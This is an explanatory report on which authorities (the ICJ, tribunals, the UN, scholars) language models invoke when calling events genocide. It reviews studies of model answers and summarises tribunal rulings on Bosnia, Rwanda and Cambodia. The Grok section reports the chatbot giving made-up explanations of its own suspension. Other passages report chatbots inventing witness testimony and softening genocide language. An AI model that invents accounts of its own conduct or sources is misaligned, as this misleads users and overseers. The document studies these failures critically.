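# Which authorities language models rely on when they call an event genocide

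## What does it mean for a language model to defer to an authority on genocide?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use chat products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to ask about history and current wars, including whether a massacre, famine or expulsion was genocide. The answer often relies on the verdict of a court, a United Nations commission, a scholars' association, a human rights organisation or a government. An authority here is any such body whose statement the model treats as a reason for its answer. Readers will tend to give the answer the same standing as that body, so it matters whether the answer was really based on the body's statement. It also matters what the reader meant by "genocide", because the word has one legal definition and several looser uses.

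### The legal definition

According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, the Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word in 1944, partly in response to the Nazi murder of the Jews, and later campaigned to have states recognise it as a crime. They did so in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), usually shortened to the Genocide Convention. It lists five acts:

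- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy all or part of the group physically
- imposing measures meant to stop the group from having children
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

Any one of these acts is genocide if the perpetrator commits it with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. The text sets no minimum number of deaths, and several of them need not kill anyone.

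Lawyers call the required aim specific intent, and it is the main thing that separates genocide from other mass crimes. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, explained it in a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), killers must mean to destroy the group itself, and choosing victims because they belong to it is not enough. The judges found overwhelming evidence of massive killings during the Bosnian war, in detention camps and particular areas across the country. Most of the victims were Bosnian Muslims, but the evidence did not convince the judges that the killers meant to destroy the group. The judges did find that intent at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men in July 1995, and they held those killings to be acts of genocide.

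Loose summaries of that judgment tend to omit two other points. First, driving a group out of a region is not in itself genocide, because removing a group differs from destroying it, but acts of "ethnic cleansing" can qualify when they are carried out to destroy the group. Second, "in part" means a substantial part, which may live in one small area. Srebrenica, for example, had about forty thousand Muslims before its capture, a small percentage of the country's Muslim population. The United Nations definitions page adds that destroying a culture is not enough, and that political groups are not among the four protected kinds.

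Conduct that is not ruled genocide may still be unlawful. The ICJ said that the other killings in Bosnia might amount to war crimes or crimes against humanity, which it had no jurisdiction to judge. A model is therefore wrong if it reports the ruling as a finding that no crime occurred.

### Guilty persons and responsible states

Individual criminal responsibility is a person's guilt of genocide, which a criminal court decides. State responsibility is a state's liability for breaching the Convention, by committing genocide or by failing to prevent or punish it. Under Article IX, states can take disputes about that liability to the ICJ, which "does not try individuals" (UN News, 2026). The Court held in 2007 that state responsibility is not criminal and can arise even if no court has convicted anyone.

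A court can find that genocide took place without finding that a state committed it. For Srebrenica, the ICJ found that genocide had taken place and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but not that Serbia had committed it. In November 2026 the Court held a state, Myanmar, responsible for committing genocide for the first time, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The sentence "the ICJ found Serbia guilty of genocide" therefore contains two errors, because the Court did not find that Serbia committed genocide and because it rules on state responsibility, not criminal guilt.

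### Four questions in one

Whether an event was genocide can be a legal question about whether the acts and the intent meet the Genocide Convention's definition. Courts are the natural authority on that question, the ICJ for states and criminal tribunals for individuals, but they are slow. *Who decides when genocide has occurred?* (Abels and Czopek, 2025) points out that the ICJ ruled on Srebrenica twelve years after the killings.

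Historians and social scientists usually ask whether an event belongs with other cases of group destruction and how such destruction starts and spreads. The research literature is the natural authority on these questions. Ernesto Verdeja, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, recommends a sociological approach that tracks violence as it reaches a growing share of the victim group. He concedes that this doesn't meet the strict standard for proving intent in an individual's trial, but he thinks it may be more useful to decision-makers while atrocities are still going on. Some scholars also object to the Convention itself. New Lines Magazine's *The Uses and Abuses of the Term Genocide in Gaza* reports the complaint that the Convention's definition is incoherent, because destroying a group could in general include destroying its social life, while one of the five acts refers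 to physical destruction. A historian can therefore call an event genocide when a court would find the intent unproven, without either being wrong.

Some events have almost no legal record. According to Global Challenges' *Genocide the war of words*, people on all sides of the wars of decolonisation denounced war crimes and crimes against humanity, but the Convention went largely unused. A model that defers only to court rulings will probably never call anything in those wars genocide.

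The political question is whether a government or parliament should call an event genocide, and what it should then do. States that have joined the Convention have agreed to prevent and punish genocide, so acknowledging one, even abroad, is "politically fraught and legally complicated", in the words of Abels and Czopek. A government is the natural authority on its own position, but it has no similar authority to settle the legal question, especially when it is an ally or an enemy of the accused.

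Genocide also has an everyday meaning. The UN acknowledges on its definitions page that the popular understanding of genocide tends to be broader than the legal definition, and many people use the word to mean mass slaughter. No institution rules on this everyday meaning. Dictionaries and opinion polls come closest, though a poll only measures how many people apply the word.

It is easy to confuse the four in the case of Gaza. In December 2025, Abels and Czopek reported that half of registered voters in the United States thought Israel's campaign amounted to genocide. Some genocide scholars and American politicians had said the same, other scholars rejected the term, and Israel denied the charge. As of November 2026, the ICJ had not ruled on the merits of South Africa's case against Israel, and the Mail & Guardian reports that written arguments alone are scheduled to run until May 2029. These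 statements can all be true because they answer different questions. If a user asks how historians see the war and the model replies that the ICJ has not ruled, the reply is accurate but doesn't answer the question.

### How an authority gets into an answer

The oldest way for an authority to influence a model's answers is through the text the model is trained on. A developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that writing well. The model learns which words tend to go together rather than storing a list of judgments with their dates and scope, so a ruling repeated on thousands of pages will generally influence it more than one that appears in a single court document. Training text also goes out of date. Abels and Czopek wrote that the ICJ had acknowledged one event, Srebrenica, as genocide. That was correct when they published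 it, but a model that learned only from articles of that period will now give the wrong count.

Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This makes some habits more likely, such as hedging on disputed matters or preferring official sources. Developers can also place instructions ahead of every conversation, and a company that builds a product on the model can add its own. Suppose such an instruction tells the model to stay neutral on contested political questions. This could determine whether the model tells a user that an event was or wasn't genocide, even though the instruction doesn't mention genocide or any court.

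The remaining route is retrieval, in which the model searches for pages before it answers. Search software picks the pages, and the product adds their text to the user's question. An answer can therefore include a judgment newer than the training text. However, the model often reads a summary of the judgment in a news report or encyclopedia article. The Mail & Guardian's report states that the Myanmar judgment does not establish the guilt of individual commanders. A shorter report might omit this limit, and the model would then have to supply it from its training or miss it.

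A single answer can draw on all of these. The date may come from the retrieved page, the phrasing from the older text, and the degree of caution from the developer's instructions.

### Citing, attributing and deferring

Take the question "Was the Srebrenica massacre genocide?" The three answers that follow are constructed illustrations, not recorded ones.

A model cites an authority when it gives other reasons for its verdict and mentions the authority as further support. For example, a model asked whether the Srebrenica massacre was genocide might answer, "Yes. Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Muslim men in order to destroy the Muslim community there, which fits the Convention's definition. The ICJ reached the same conclusion in 2007."

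A language model attributes a view when it reports who holds it without adopting it. For example, a model might write, "The ICJ concluded in 2007 that the killings at Srebrenica were acts of genocide," without giving its own verdict.

It defers when it lets the authority's verdict decide: "Yes, it was genocide, because the ICJ ruled in 2007 that it was."

Suppose the Court had ruled the other way. The citing answer should still be yes, perhaps noting that the judges disagreed. The attributing answer would report the opposite finding, still without giving a verdict of its own. The deferring answer would change from yes to no.

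Even when a model only attributes a judgment to an authority, someone or something has chosen whose view to report, and many readers will take "the ICJ concluded that it was genocide" as a yes. Deference also comes in degrees, even among courts. In 2007 the ICJ treated the factual findings of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as "highly persuasive" and gave due weight to the tribunal's view of intent, but insisted on determining the facts for itself. It saw no reason to depart from the tribunal's findings on Srebrenica. A model could similarly take the facts from a tribunal and work through the legal definition itself.

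Deferring to a court that has ruled is a sensible policy on the legal question. The tribunal's judges heard people with direct experience of the events and watched lawyers cross-examine them, and a model has done neither. Deference becomes doubtful when the user asked a different question, or when the court decided something narrower than the model's answer suggests.

### When the named authority did not decide the answer

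Whether a model defers depends on what decides its answer, and the answer's wording is weak evidence of that. The model predicts the word "because" in the deferring answer above the same way it predicts every other word. People who call an event genocide very often cite a court, so a model trained on their writing will tend to cite one too, whether or not the ruling influenced its verdict.

Suppose a model retrieves an encyclopedia article whose opening sentence calls an event a genocide, with a footnote referring to a UN commission. Asked whether the event was genocide, the model answers yes and names the commission. If the encyclopedia's editors then soften the opening sentence but keep the footnote, and the model switches to "disputed", the editors influenced its first answer more than the commission did, even though the answer named only the commission. The developer's influence can be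 just as hard to see. A model that has learned to avoid verdicts on current wars might give the lack of a court ruling as its reason. If it still avoids a verdict after a court rules, the lack of a ruling was not why it avoided one before.

Srebrenica is a poor case for finding out which authority influences a model's answer, because the tribunal and the ICJ agree about it and "the Srebrenica genocide" is a common phrase. If any one of these were missing, the model would very likely still answer yes, so an observer cannot tell from the answer which of them mattered, and perhaps no single one did. Events on which the authorities disagree are more informative, because a model that follows the court will answer differently from one that follows the scholars. Even then, an observer has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The source-swap test does this by keeping a claim fixed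 and changing only the body it is attributed to.

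## Which authorities have models named in recorded answers?

Journalists and researchers have recorded models citing the ICJ, the Genocide Convention, United Nations bodies, criminal tribunals and human rights organisations in answers about genocide. They have also recorded models giving confident verdicts without naming any authority. The researchers mostly wanted to measure accuracy or political bias, so their studies contain more evidence about whether an answer was right than about whose judgment it relied on. All of these answers predate 19 November 2026, when the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide.

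### Grok's replies about Gaza

In August 2025, the chatbot Grok cited four authorities for its claim that genocide was taking place in Gaza. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which answers users in public posts on his social network X. X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August. When users later asked why, Grok replied that it had accused Israel and the United States of committing genocide. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) quotes the reply, which cited "ICJ rulings of plausible genocide", findings by Amnesty International and the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, and UN reports that described starvation in Gaza as deliberate. According to Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025), Grok also wrote that others denied the intent but that the facts supported the charge.

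Grok's answers varied between yes, no and undecided within about two days. In one reply, Grok wrote that the ICJ had found a "plausible" risk of genocide but that intent was unproven, and concluded that war crimes were likely. The New Arab also found replies in which Grok described immense suffering in Gaza but wrote that Israel's conduct did not meet the Convention's definition, and others that repeated the accusation of genocide.

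Grok gave both the accusation and the more cautious answer after its account was suspended. Arab News describes the cautious reply as a revision, but the replies that name the four authorities also date from after the suspension. This is evidence that Grok's answers were inconsistent, but only weak evidence that the suspension changed them.

Grok cited the ICJ for two of its verdicts and misdescribed the Court's position both times. In the ICJ's interim orders, "plausible" describes the rights that a state asks the Court to protect, not how likely genocide is. These orders don't decide whether genocide occurred, so a writer can cite one alongside almost any verdict. The order can't explain why Grok accused Israel in one reply and called intent unproven in another.

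The UN reports of starvation also don't establish genocide on their own, because deliberate starvation is genocide only if it is intended to destroy the group. The Grok reply that The New Arab quotes attributes reports of starvation to the UN, but not a finding of genocide.

The newspaper suggests that Grok's answers may have varied with the user or with the sources Grok drew on. The differences may also be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The press reports do not include the users' full questions, the pages Grok retrieved or the model version, so they don't show which explanation is right.

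The New Arab dates Grok's first accusation of genocide to March 2025, but the evidence is weaker. In the only exchange it quotes, Grok was asked to name in one word a country that justifies killing children and babies, and it answered "Israel". The question doesn't mention genocide, and Grok couldn't cite an authority in a one-word answer.

Grok's explanations of its own suspension are not evidence of what happened, because a model can write a fluent account of a decision it has no information about. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, lists several of these explanations: a technical bug, X's policy on hateful conduct, and incorrect answers that users had flagged. A Grok post that soon disappeared also included the claim, supposedly based on X's logs, that pro-Israel groups had coordinated complaints. X gave no official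 explanation. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it, though he had an obvious interest in playing the episode down.

Grok wrote that an update in July had loosened its filters and led it to answer bluntly on Gaza. This claim comes from the same series of contradictory posts and needs confirmation from xAI or from a test of the model before and after the update. If it is true, xAI's settings had more to do with the accusation than any of the four named authorities.

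### Court verdicts that models missed or misreported

Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, put the question of genocide to models more systematically. They asked nine questions about each of four atrocities:

- the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–1933 in Soviet Ukraine
- the Holocaust
- the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia
- the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda

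Most of the questions echoed deniers' claims, and one in each set asked whether the word "genocide" accurately describes the event. The researchers asked each question in English and again in Ukrainian, German, Khmer or French, depending on the case. On 11 November 2024 they collected 370 answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B. Each model had to answer yes or no and justify its choice. Thirty-seven answers, or 10%, differed from what the experts expected. When the researchers repeated the exercise in March 2025, about 96% of the yes-or-no answers stayed the same.

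One question asked whether Tutsis had committed genocide against Hutus in eastern Zaire in 1996–1997. Most answers were no, on the grounds either that no international authority had declared the violence a genocide or that it didn't meet the legal criteria. Only the first reason depends on what an authority has declared. Ulloa and colleagues count the two reasons together, so it is unclear how many models treated the missing declaration as decisive. Llama answered in French that the massacres of Hutu refugees could be described as genocide, but noted that this was controversial. The researchers did not consider Llama inaccurate, and they warned that the other models' certainty might be false.

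No international court has ruled that the Holodomor was genocide, yet all the models accepted the word in both languages. If their answers had depended on an international ruling, they would have been hesitant here too. The models may have relied on historians, governments or how often people call it genocide, but the study doesn't show which, because the researchers mainly examined the justifications for wrong answers.

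Models also got a verdict wrong when the question named the court. Many regard Théoneste Bagosora, a Rwandan, as the mastermind of the 1994 genocide. The UN's criminal tribunal for Rwanda convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity but acquitted him of conspiracy to commit genocide. Most of the models said yes when asked whether he had been convicted of conspiracy. The error matters because critics of the Rwandan government's account cite the acquittal as evidence that nobody planned the killings in advance.

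The Cambodian questions produced 20 of the 37 errors, 18 of them in Khmer. Asked in Khmer whether "genocide" was the right word, Claude replied that it was not entirely correct, because the Khmer Rouge hadn't meant to kill a specific ethnic group. This overlooked the Vietnamese and the Cham, two minorities against whom the Khmer Rouge tribunal had found genocide. But Claude's reason does fit most of the victims, who were ethnic Khmers and whose deaths the tribunal did not treat as genocide. The researchers expected a plain yes because they were using "genocide" in a broader, non-legal sense. A model that followed the tribunal closely could not have answered with a plain yes or no.

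The published list of expected answers gives "no" for whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese, although the same paper reports that the tribunal found they did. This may be a misprint, but it makes the count of errors on Cambodia less certain.

### The language of the question

Llama and Mixtral both agreed that "genocide" accurately describes the killing of Jews in Europe when asked in English, but both disagreed when asked in German. Ulloa and colleagues explain that German speakers use the general word less often for the Holocaust because many feel that it fails to capture what was exceptional about it. Mixtral seemed to be making that distinction. Llama objected pedantically to the dates in the question, preferring 1933–1945 to 1930–1950. Neither model was denying the Holocaust, but a reader who saw only the "no" could easily think so.

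In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) compared languages on a larger set of answers. They wrote 74 questions about atrocities against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in wartime Ukraine and put them to three chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which gave 666 answers. The answers date from September 2023 and come from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

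The most accurate combination of chatbot and language matched the researchers' reference answers only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian matched them around 30% of the time or less. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian to questions about atrocities against Ukrainians, but it did substantially better on the same questions in other languages. The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, which Bard and ChatGPT answered correctly about 70% of the time in English.

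Makhortykh and colleagues measured the accuracy of three chatbots' answers and did not count the authorities they named. More than half of the prompts to Bard led it to invent something, and the inventions across the three chatbots included quotations from nonexistent witnesses and testimonies, which make an answer look supported by evidence. ChatGPT sometimes told users to rely on "historical records, research, and reputable sources" without naming any, so a reader can't check them.

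The chatbots also made moral judgments in their own voice, calling events tragic, horrific or a dark chapter in history. ChatGPT did so in more than half of its English and Russian answers, and Bing Chat in about 20% to 25%. When asked about atrocities against Ukrainians, Bing Chat made such judgments in over 60% of its Ukrainian answers but in none of its English answers to the same questions.

### Verdicts that name no authority

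*Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) compared ChatGPT with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, in March 2025. The researchers asked the free web version of each model 50 political questions in English, once each. When asked "Who caused the Armenian genocide?", both models named the Ottoman Empire, under the government of the Committee of Union and Progress, in almost the same words. In the quoted passages, neither model named a court, a parliament or a historian.

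This is largely because the question already calls the event a genocide and asks only who was responsible. Both models accepted the word without argument, but their answers don't show whether either would have used it if a user had asked neutrally what happened to the Armenians in 1915.

On Ukraine, the same two models gave similar answers but supported them with different authorities. Asked whether the conflict with Russia was a "special operation", Russia's official name for its invasion, ChatGPT answered that it was an invasion and a war, and pointed to the UN, NATO and human rights organisations. DeepSeek referred to Ukraine and much of the international community, who regard Russia's actions as unlawful aggression, and then set out China's official position at some length. Although the question wasn't about genocide, the answers show that a model's choice of authorities can reveal a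 political outlook even when its basic account of events does not.

Pacheco and colleagues also asked whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza and whether the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, were suffering a "quiet genocide". Their paper doesn't quote the answers. It reports that DeepSeek answered the Uyghur question, but when the researchers showed it ChatGPT's answer and asked it to compare the two, it replied with a stock message suggesting another topic. The researchers think DeepSeek's website, rather than the model, blocks such answers, because on other questions they saw the model begin a reply before the stock message replaced it. If so, a filter can remove an answer regardless of which authority the model was about to cite.

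A model can also avoid a verdict by choosing milder words. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote an accurate and a revisionist summary of each. They asked five small and medium-sized models to write about the events in eleven formats, from textbook chapters to social media posts. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the accurate summary. When requests were neutral, the share of texts that were not closer to it ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. When requests pushed for the revisionist version, the range was 80.7% to 96.9%.

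Under neutral requests, outright denial made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of the inaccurate texts, depending on the model. The most common fault overall was softening or omitting the worst facts. The researchers' hypothetical example is a text that calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict". About 45% of Grok-3-mini's inaccurate texts presented the accurate and revisionist accounts as equally valid or reported both without concluding which was right. Reporting who holds each view is reasonable while a question is open, but it misleads when the evidence is settled and one side is denying it.

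Fact checks, textbook chapters and structured records, which all asked for sources, produced the most accurate texts, while social media posts and museum labels were among the least accurate. Asking for sources may therefore improve accuracy, but the formats also differ in length and purpose, so the study can't isolate the effect. The study is also limited because no professional historian helped write the summaries and the events cover far more than genocide.

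### The same law for two countries

When no court has ruled, a model can still apply the legal definition itself. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the law evenly to different countries. It used 61 invented scenarios of international crimes, six of them genocide, set in the future so that they couldn't match real events. Each scenario has two versions. In one, for example, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the other Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russian civilians in the same way, in the same town and year.

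The study, published in August 2026, covers 5,600 pairs of prompts and seven models that anyone can download. The researchers asked each model to classify the acts in law, rate their severity, defend the aggressor or argue for the victim. They used 16 pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, and 16 control pairs that were either fictional or on peaceful terms, such as France and Germany. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers to each scenario on their language, how seriously they treated the acts, the depth of their arguments, the legal standards they applied and how they assigned blame. It gave up to three points for each kind of difference, so scores range from 0, meaning equal treatment, to 15.

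| Model | Countries in conflict or tension | Control pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control pairs, and the differences are too large to put down to chance. But the raw scores exaggerate the unevenness, because about two thirds of it appears even when the countries keep the same roles. Abboud and colleagues found that the average score on the conflict and tension scenarios was 2.54 when they only reworded the opening sentence and 3.78 when they swapped the countries.

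Some of the rest comes from models disputing the scenario. In 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries. Similarly, Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on Yemenis, but objected in the reverse version that Yemen's forces had no such capacity. The objection may well be accurate, but two users who ask matching questions still get different answers.

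The clearest example involving genocide comes from Mistral-Small-3.2. In the scenario, one country's armed forces abduct about 3,500 children under 15 from another country's communities, force them to fight and execute those who try to escape. The researchers asked how the law classifies these acts. When Azerbaijan was the aggressor and the children were Armenian, the model included a section on genocide and wrote that the acts could qualify if they were part of an effort to destroy the group. It didn't mention genocide when Armenia was the aggressor.

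The researchers had written the scenario as a war crime, but Mistral had some basis for raising genocide, since forcibly transferring a group's children is one of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. Its fault was raising genocide for only one set of victims. Both times, the question told the model to apply the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Perhaps Mistral had learned to associate Armenians with genocide from the many texts about 1915. The researchers didn't test that explanation, but they accept that real country names can trigger such associations. They chose this example to show a wide disparity. Its score was 5.5, and only about a tenth of comparable pairs scored higher.

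## What have criminal tribunals ruled to be genocide?

Criminal courts have convicted people of genocide for crimes in Bosnia, Rwanda, Cambodia and Iraq, but most of these convictions cover less than the event's popular name suggests. Courts try named people on charges that specify a group of victims, a place and a period, whereas a name such as "the Bosnian genocide" has no such limits. A model that cites a conviction to support such a name can easily attribute to the judges a finding they never made.

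### Srebrenica

The UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993. The tribunal closed in 2017, and a successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), took over its remaining work. Every genocide conviction that survived appeal at either court concerns Srebrenica in July 1995.

The ICTY's first genocide conviction came in 2001, when trial judges found Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, guilty as a perpetrator. The appeals judges unanimously found that "genocide was committed in Srebrenica in 1995", according to the ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the Case The Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstić* (2004). But they convicted Krstić only of aiding and abetting it because, the news agency SENSE reported, he had helped the principal perpetrators without sharing their specific intent.

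In 2010, trial judges convicted two Bosnian Serb security officers, Vujadin Popović and Ljubiša Beara, of genocide and sentenced them to life. They convicted a third, Drago Nikolić, of aiding and abetting genocide. In 2012, trial judges sentenced Zdravko Tolimir, the army's intelligence chief, to life for genocide. They also found genocide in the nearby enclave of Žepa, where Bosnian Serb forces killed three local leaders, but appeals judges reversed that finding in 2015. In an earlier Srebrenica case, appeals judges reversed the brigade commander Vidoje Blagojević's conviction for complicity in genocide and left him with a 15-year sentence for other crimes, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Vidoje Blagojević and Dragan Jokić*.

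The case against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serbs' wartime president, shows how judges establish intent when nobody has confessed to it. According to the ICTY's *Trial Judgement Summary for Radovan Karadžić* (2016), Bosnian Serb forces bussed about 30,000 women, children and elderly men out of the Srebrenica area, separated the men and boys, and killed those they caught, whether or not they were soldiers. The judges concluded that the forces meant to kill every able-bodied Muslim man from Srebrenica. Because a community that loses all these men may die out, the judges found that the only reasonable inference was that the organisers intended to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica as such.

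In deciding whether Karadžić shared that intent, the judges relied heavily on a telephone call at about 8 p.m. on 13 July, in which he and a local official discussed thousands of prisoners in code, as "goods" to be put in "warehouses". They held that he was part of the plan to kill only from that call onwards. They found him responsible for earlier killings as a commander who had failed to punish his subordinates.

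The same judgment puts the number killed at 5,115 or more, lower than the ICJ's figure of over 7,000. The lower number covers only the killings listed in the indictment, so a model shouldn't present it as the death toll of the massacre.

In 2019, appeals judges upheld Karadžić's genocide conviction and raised his sentence from 40 years to life (IRMCT, *Appeal Judgement Summary for Radovan Karadžić*, 2019). In 2021, Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army, lost his appeal against his genocide conviction and life sentence.

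### The acquittals elsewhere in Bosnia

Prosecutors also charged Karadžić and Mladić with genocide in other Bosnian municipalities in 1992. The judges acquitted both men of that charge, but for different reasons.

Karadžić's charge covered seven municipalities, including Prijedor, Foča and Zvornik. The trial judges found that Serb forces there had killed Bosnian Muslims and Croats and caused others serious bodily or mental harm, both acts listed in the Genocide Convention. They also found that conditions in the detention camps were terrible, but they were not convinced that the camps were meant to destroy the groups physically. The leadership's common plan was to remove Muslims and Croats permanently from territory that the Bosnian Serbs claimed, so an intent to destroy the groups was not the only reasonable inference.

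Mladić's trial judges went further. A majority found that some of the direct perpetrators in five municipalities intended to destroy a part of the Bosnian Muslim group, according to the IRMCT's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Prosecutor v. Ratko Mladić* (2021). The judges still acquitted him of genocide in those municipalities, because they doubted that this part was substantial and that the Bosnian Serb leadership had any genocidal intent. On appeal, the prosecution argued that each community was substantial. The appeals judges, with two dissenting, replied that the five together made up about 6.7% of Bosnian Muslims and that destroying them would not have threatened the survival of the group as a whole.

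Srebrenica's Muslims were a smaller share than the five communities combined, so the percentage alone can't explain why the rulings differed. In Krstić's case the appeals judges had treated numbers as a starting point. They also considered the town's strategic position and its prominence as a UN "safe area", whose fall would show other Bosnian Muslims how vulnerable they were. A model that attributes the acquittals to too few victims leaves out these other factors.

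The charge against Karadžić also changed status several times. Trial judges dismissed it in June 2012, midway through the trial, because they found no evidence that could support a conviction. Appeals judges reinstated it the next year (ICTY, 2013). The trial judges acquitted him of it in 2016, and the acquittal was upheld on appeal in 2019, with one judge dissenting. A model that retrieves a news report from 2013 could easily describe the charge as still open.

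The tribunal convicted both men of crimes against humanity for the 1992 campaign, including persecution, extermination and deportation. Detektor's *Was the Karadzic Verdict a Just Reckoning* (2016) objects to commentators who took the acquittal as a denial of the facts, since the judges accepted those facts and described them over hundreds of pages. Still, the legal category matters to many survivors. According to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, survivors of the Prijedor camps in particular had hoped for a second genocide conviction against Mladić.

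"Bosnian genocide" is therefore ambiguous. Some writers use it for the whole campaign of killing and expulsion from 1992 to 1995, and others for Srebrenica alone. Only the narrower use matches the tribunal's genocide convictions.

### What the German courts added

In 1997, however, a court in Düsseldorf convicted Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb paramilitary leader, of genocide committed in 1992 in the Doboj region of northern Bosnia. A model would therefore be wrong to write that no court has ever found genocide in Bosnia outside Srebrenica. Germany could try Jorgić because its law allows its courts to judge genocide committed abroad by foreigners. According to IWPR's *Bosniaks Still Seek Serbia Genocide Conviction*, German courts convicted three Bosnian Serbs, including Jorgić, on genocide charges.

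The German judges used a wider definition than the ICTY. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jorgic v. Germany* (2007), they held that a perpetrator need only intend to destroy the group "as a social unit", with its distinct character and sense of belonging together, rather than physically or biologically. They pointed out that two of the Convention's five acts, preventing births and transferring children, do not kill any member of the group. Krstić's trial judges rejected this reading in 2001. They held that international law covered only physical or biological destruction, although attacks on a group's culture could serve as evidence of an intent to destroy it physically.

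Jorgić complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished him for something that wasn't genocide when he did it. The judges unanimously ruled against him. They found the German reading consistent with the essence of the crime, and noted that some scholars and the UN General Assembly had taken a similar view by the end of 1992. He could not have relied on the narrower rulings of the ICTY and the ICJ, which came later. But the judges did not rule that the German definition was the right one, or convict anyone of genocide. A model that cites them as having "confirmed genocide in Doboj" overstates what they did.

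In 2004 the Düsseldorf court reopened the part of the case concerning 22 killings in the village of Grabska, because the only person who claimed to have seen them had lied in other statements. The court then discontinued that part, but the genocide conviction and eight murder convictions remained final.

According to *International crimes*, the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law, a national court may interpret the definition of genocide broadly only if the interpretation fits the essence of the crime and the defendant couldn't have relied on a narrower one. Lithuania had extended its genocide law to cover political groups. In 2015 the European Court ruled against Lithuania for applying that law to the 1953 killing of two anti-Soviet partisans, because the killer could not have foreseen that it would count as genocide.

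### Rwanda

The popular name and the court rulings match much more closely for Rwanda. In September 1998 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of the Taba district, of genocide. He was the first person an international court had convicted of genocide after a trial. The judges established that genocide against the Tutsi had taken place in Rwanda in 1994 before considering what Akayesu himself had done. They also held that rape can be an act of genocide when the perpetrator commits it with intent to destroy the group.

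For years afterwards, prosecutors had to prove the genocide again in each new trial. In the case against Édouard Karemera and two other politicians, they asked the judges to accept without evidence that it had happened, through a procedure called judicial notice. The trial judges refused, partly because they thought this would make the prosecution's task easier. According to Heller's *Prosecutor v. Karemera, Ngirumpatse, & Nzirorera* (2017), the appeals judges overruled them in June 2006 and held that the genocide against the Tutsi was a "fact of common knowledge", which trial judges must accept.

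The ICTR (2006) explained that such facts are widely known and beyond reasonable dispute, and that judges may not require proof of them. Its other historical examples included the Holocaust and apartheid in South Africa. After the ruling, prosecutors still had to prove each defendant's acts and intent.

Mamiya (2007), in *Taking Judicial Notice of Genocide?*, criticised the decision on legal and policy grounds but accepted that no internationally respected commentator doubted the genocide. His objection is about how a court should establish such a fact, so a model would misrepresent him if it listed him among people who dispute the genocide.

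The Karemera ruling is the closest that any of these tribunals has come to a verdict on a whole event. Prosecutors had asked the judges to accept as fact that there was a genocide against the Tutsi across Rwanda between 6 April and 17 July 1994. The killers also murdered many Hutus who opposed them, but those murders are crimes against humanity rather than genocide unless the killers intended to destroy a protected group. The term "the Rwandan genocide" often covers both the Tutsi and Hutu victims.

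### Cambodia

The gap is widest for Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people between 1975 and 1979. The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a Cambodian court with national and international judges, tried a few surviving leaders. In November 2018, in *Case 002/02*, the court convicted Nuon Chea, the movement's second in command, and Khieu Samphan, the former head of state, of genocide against the Vietnamese. It also convicted Nuon Chea of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim minority, holding him responsible as a superior for his subordinates' crimes.

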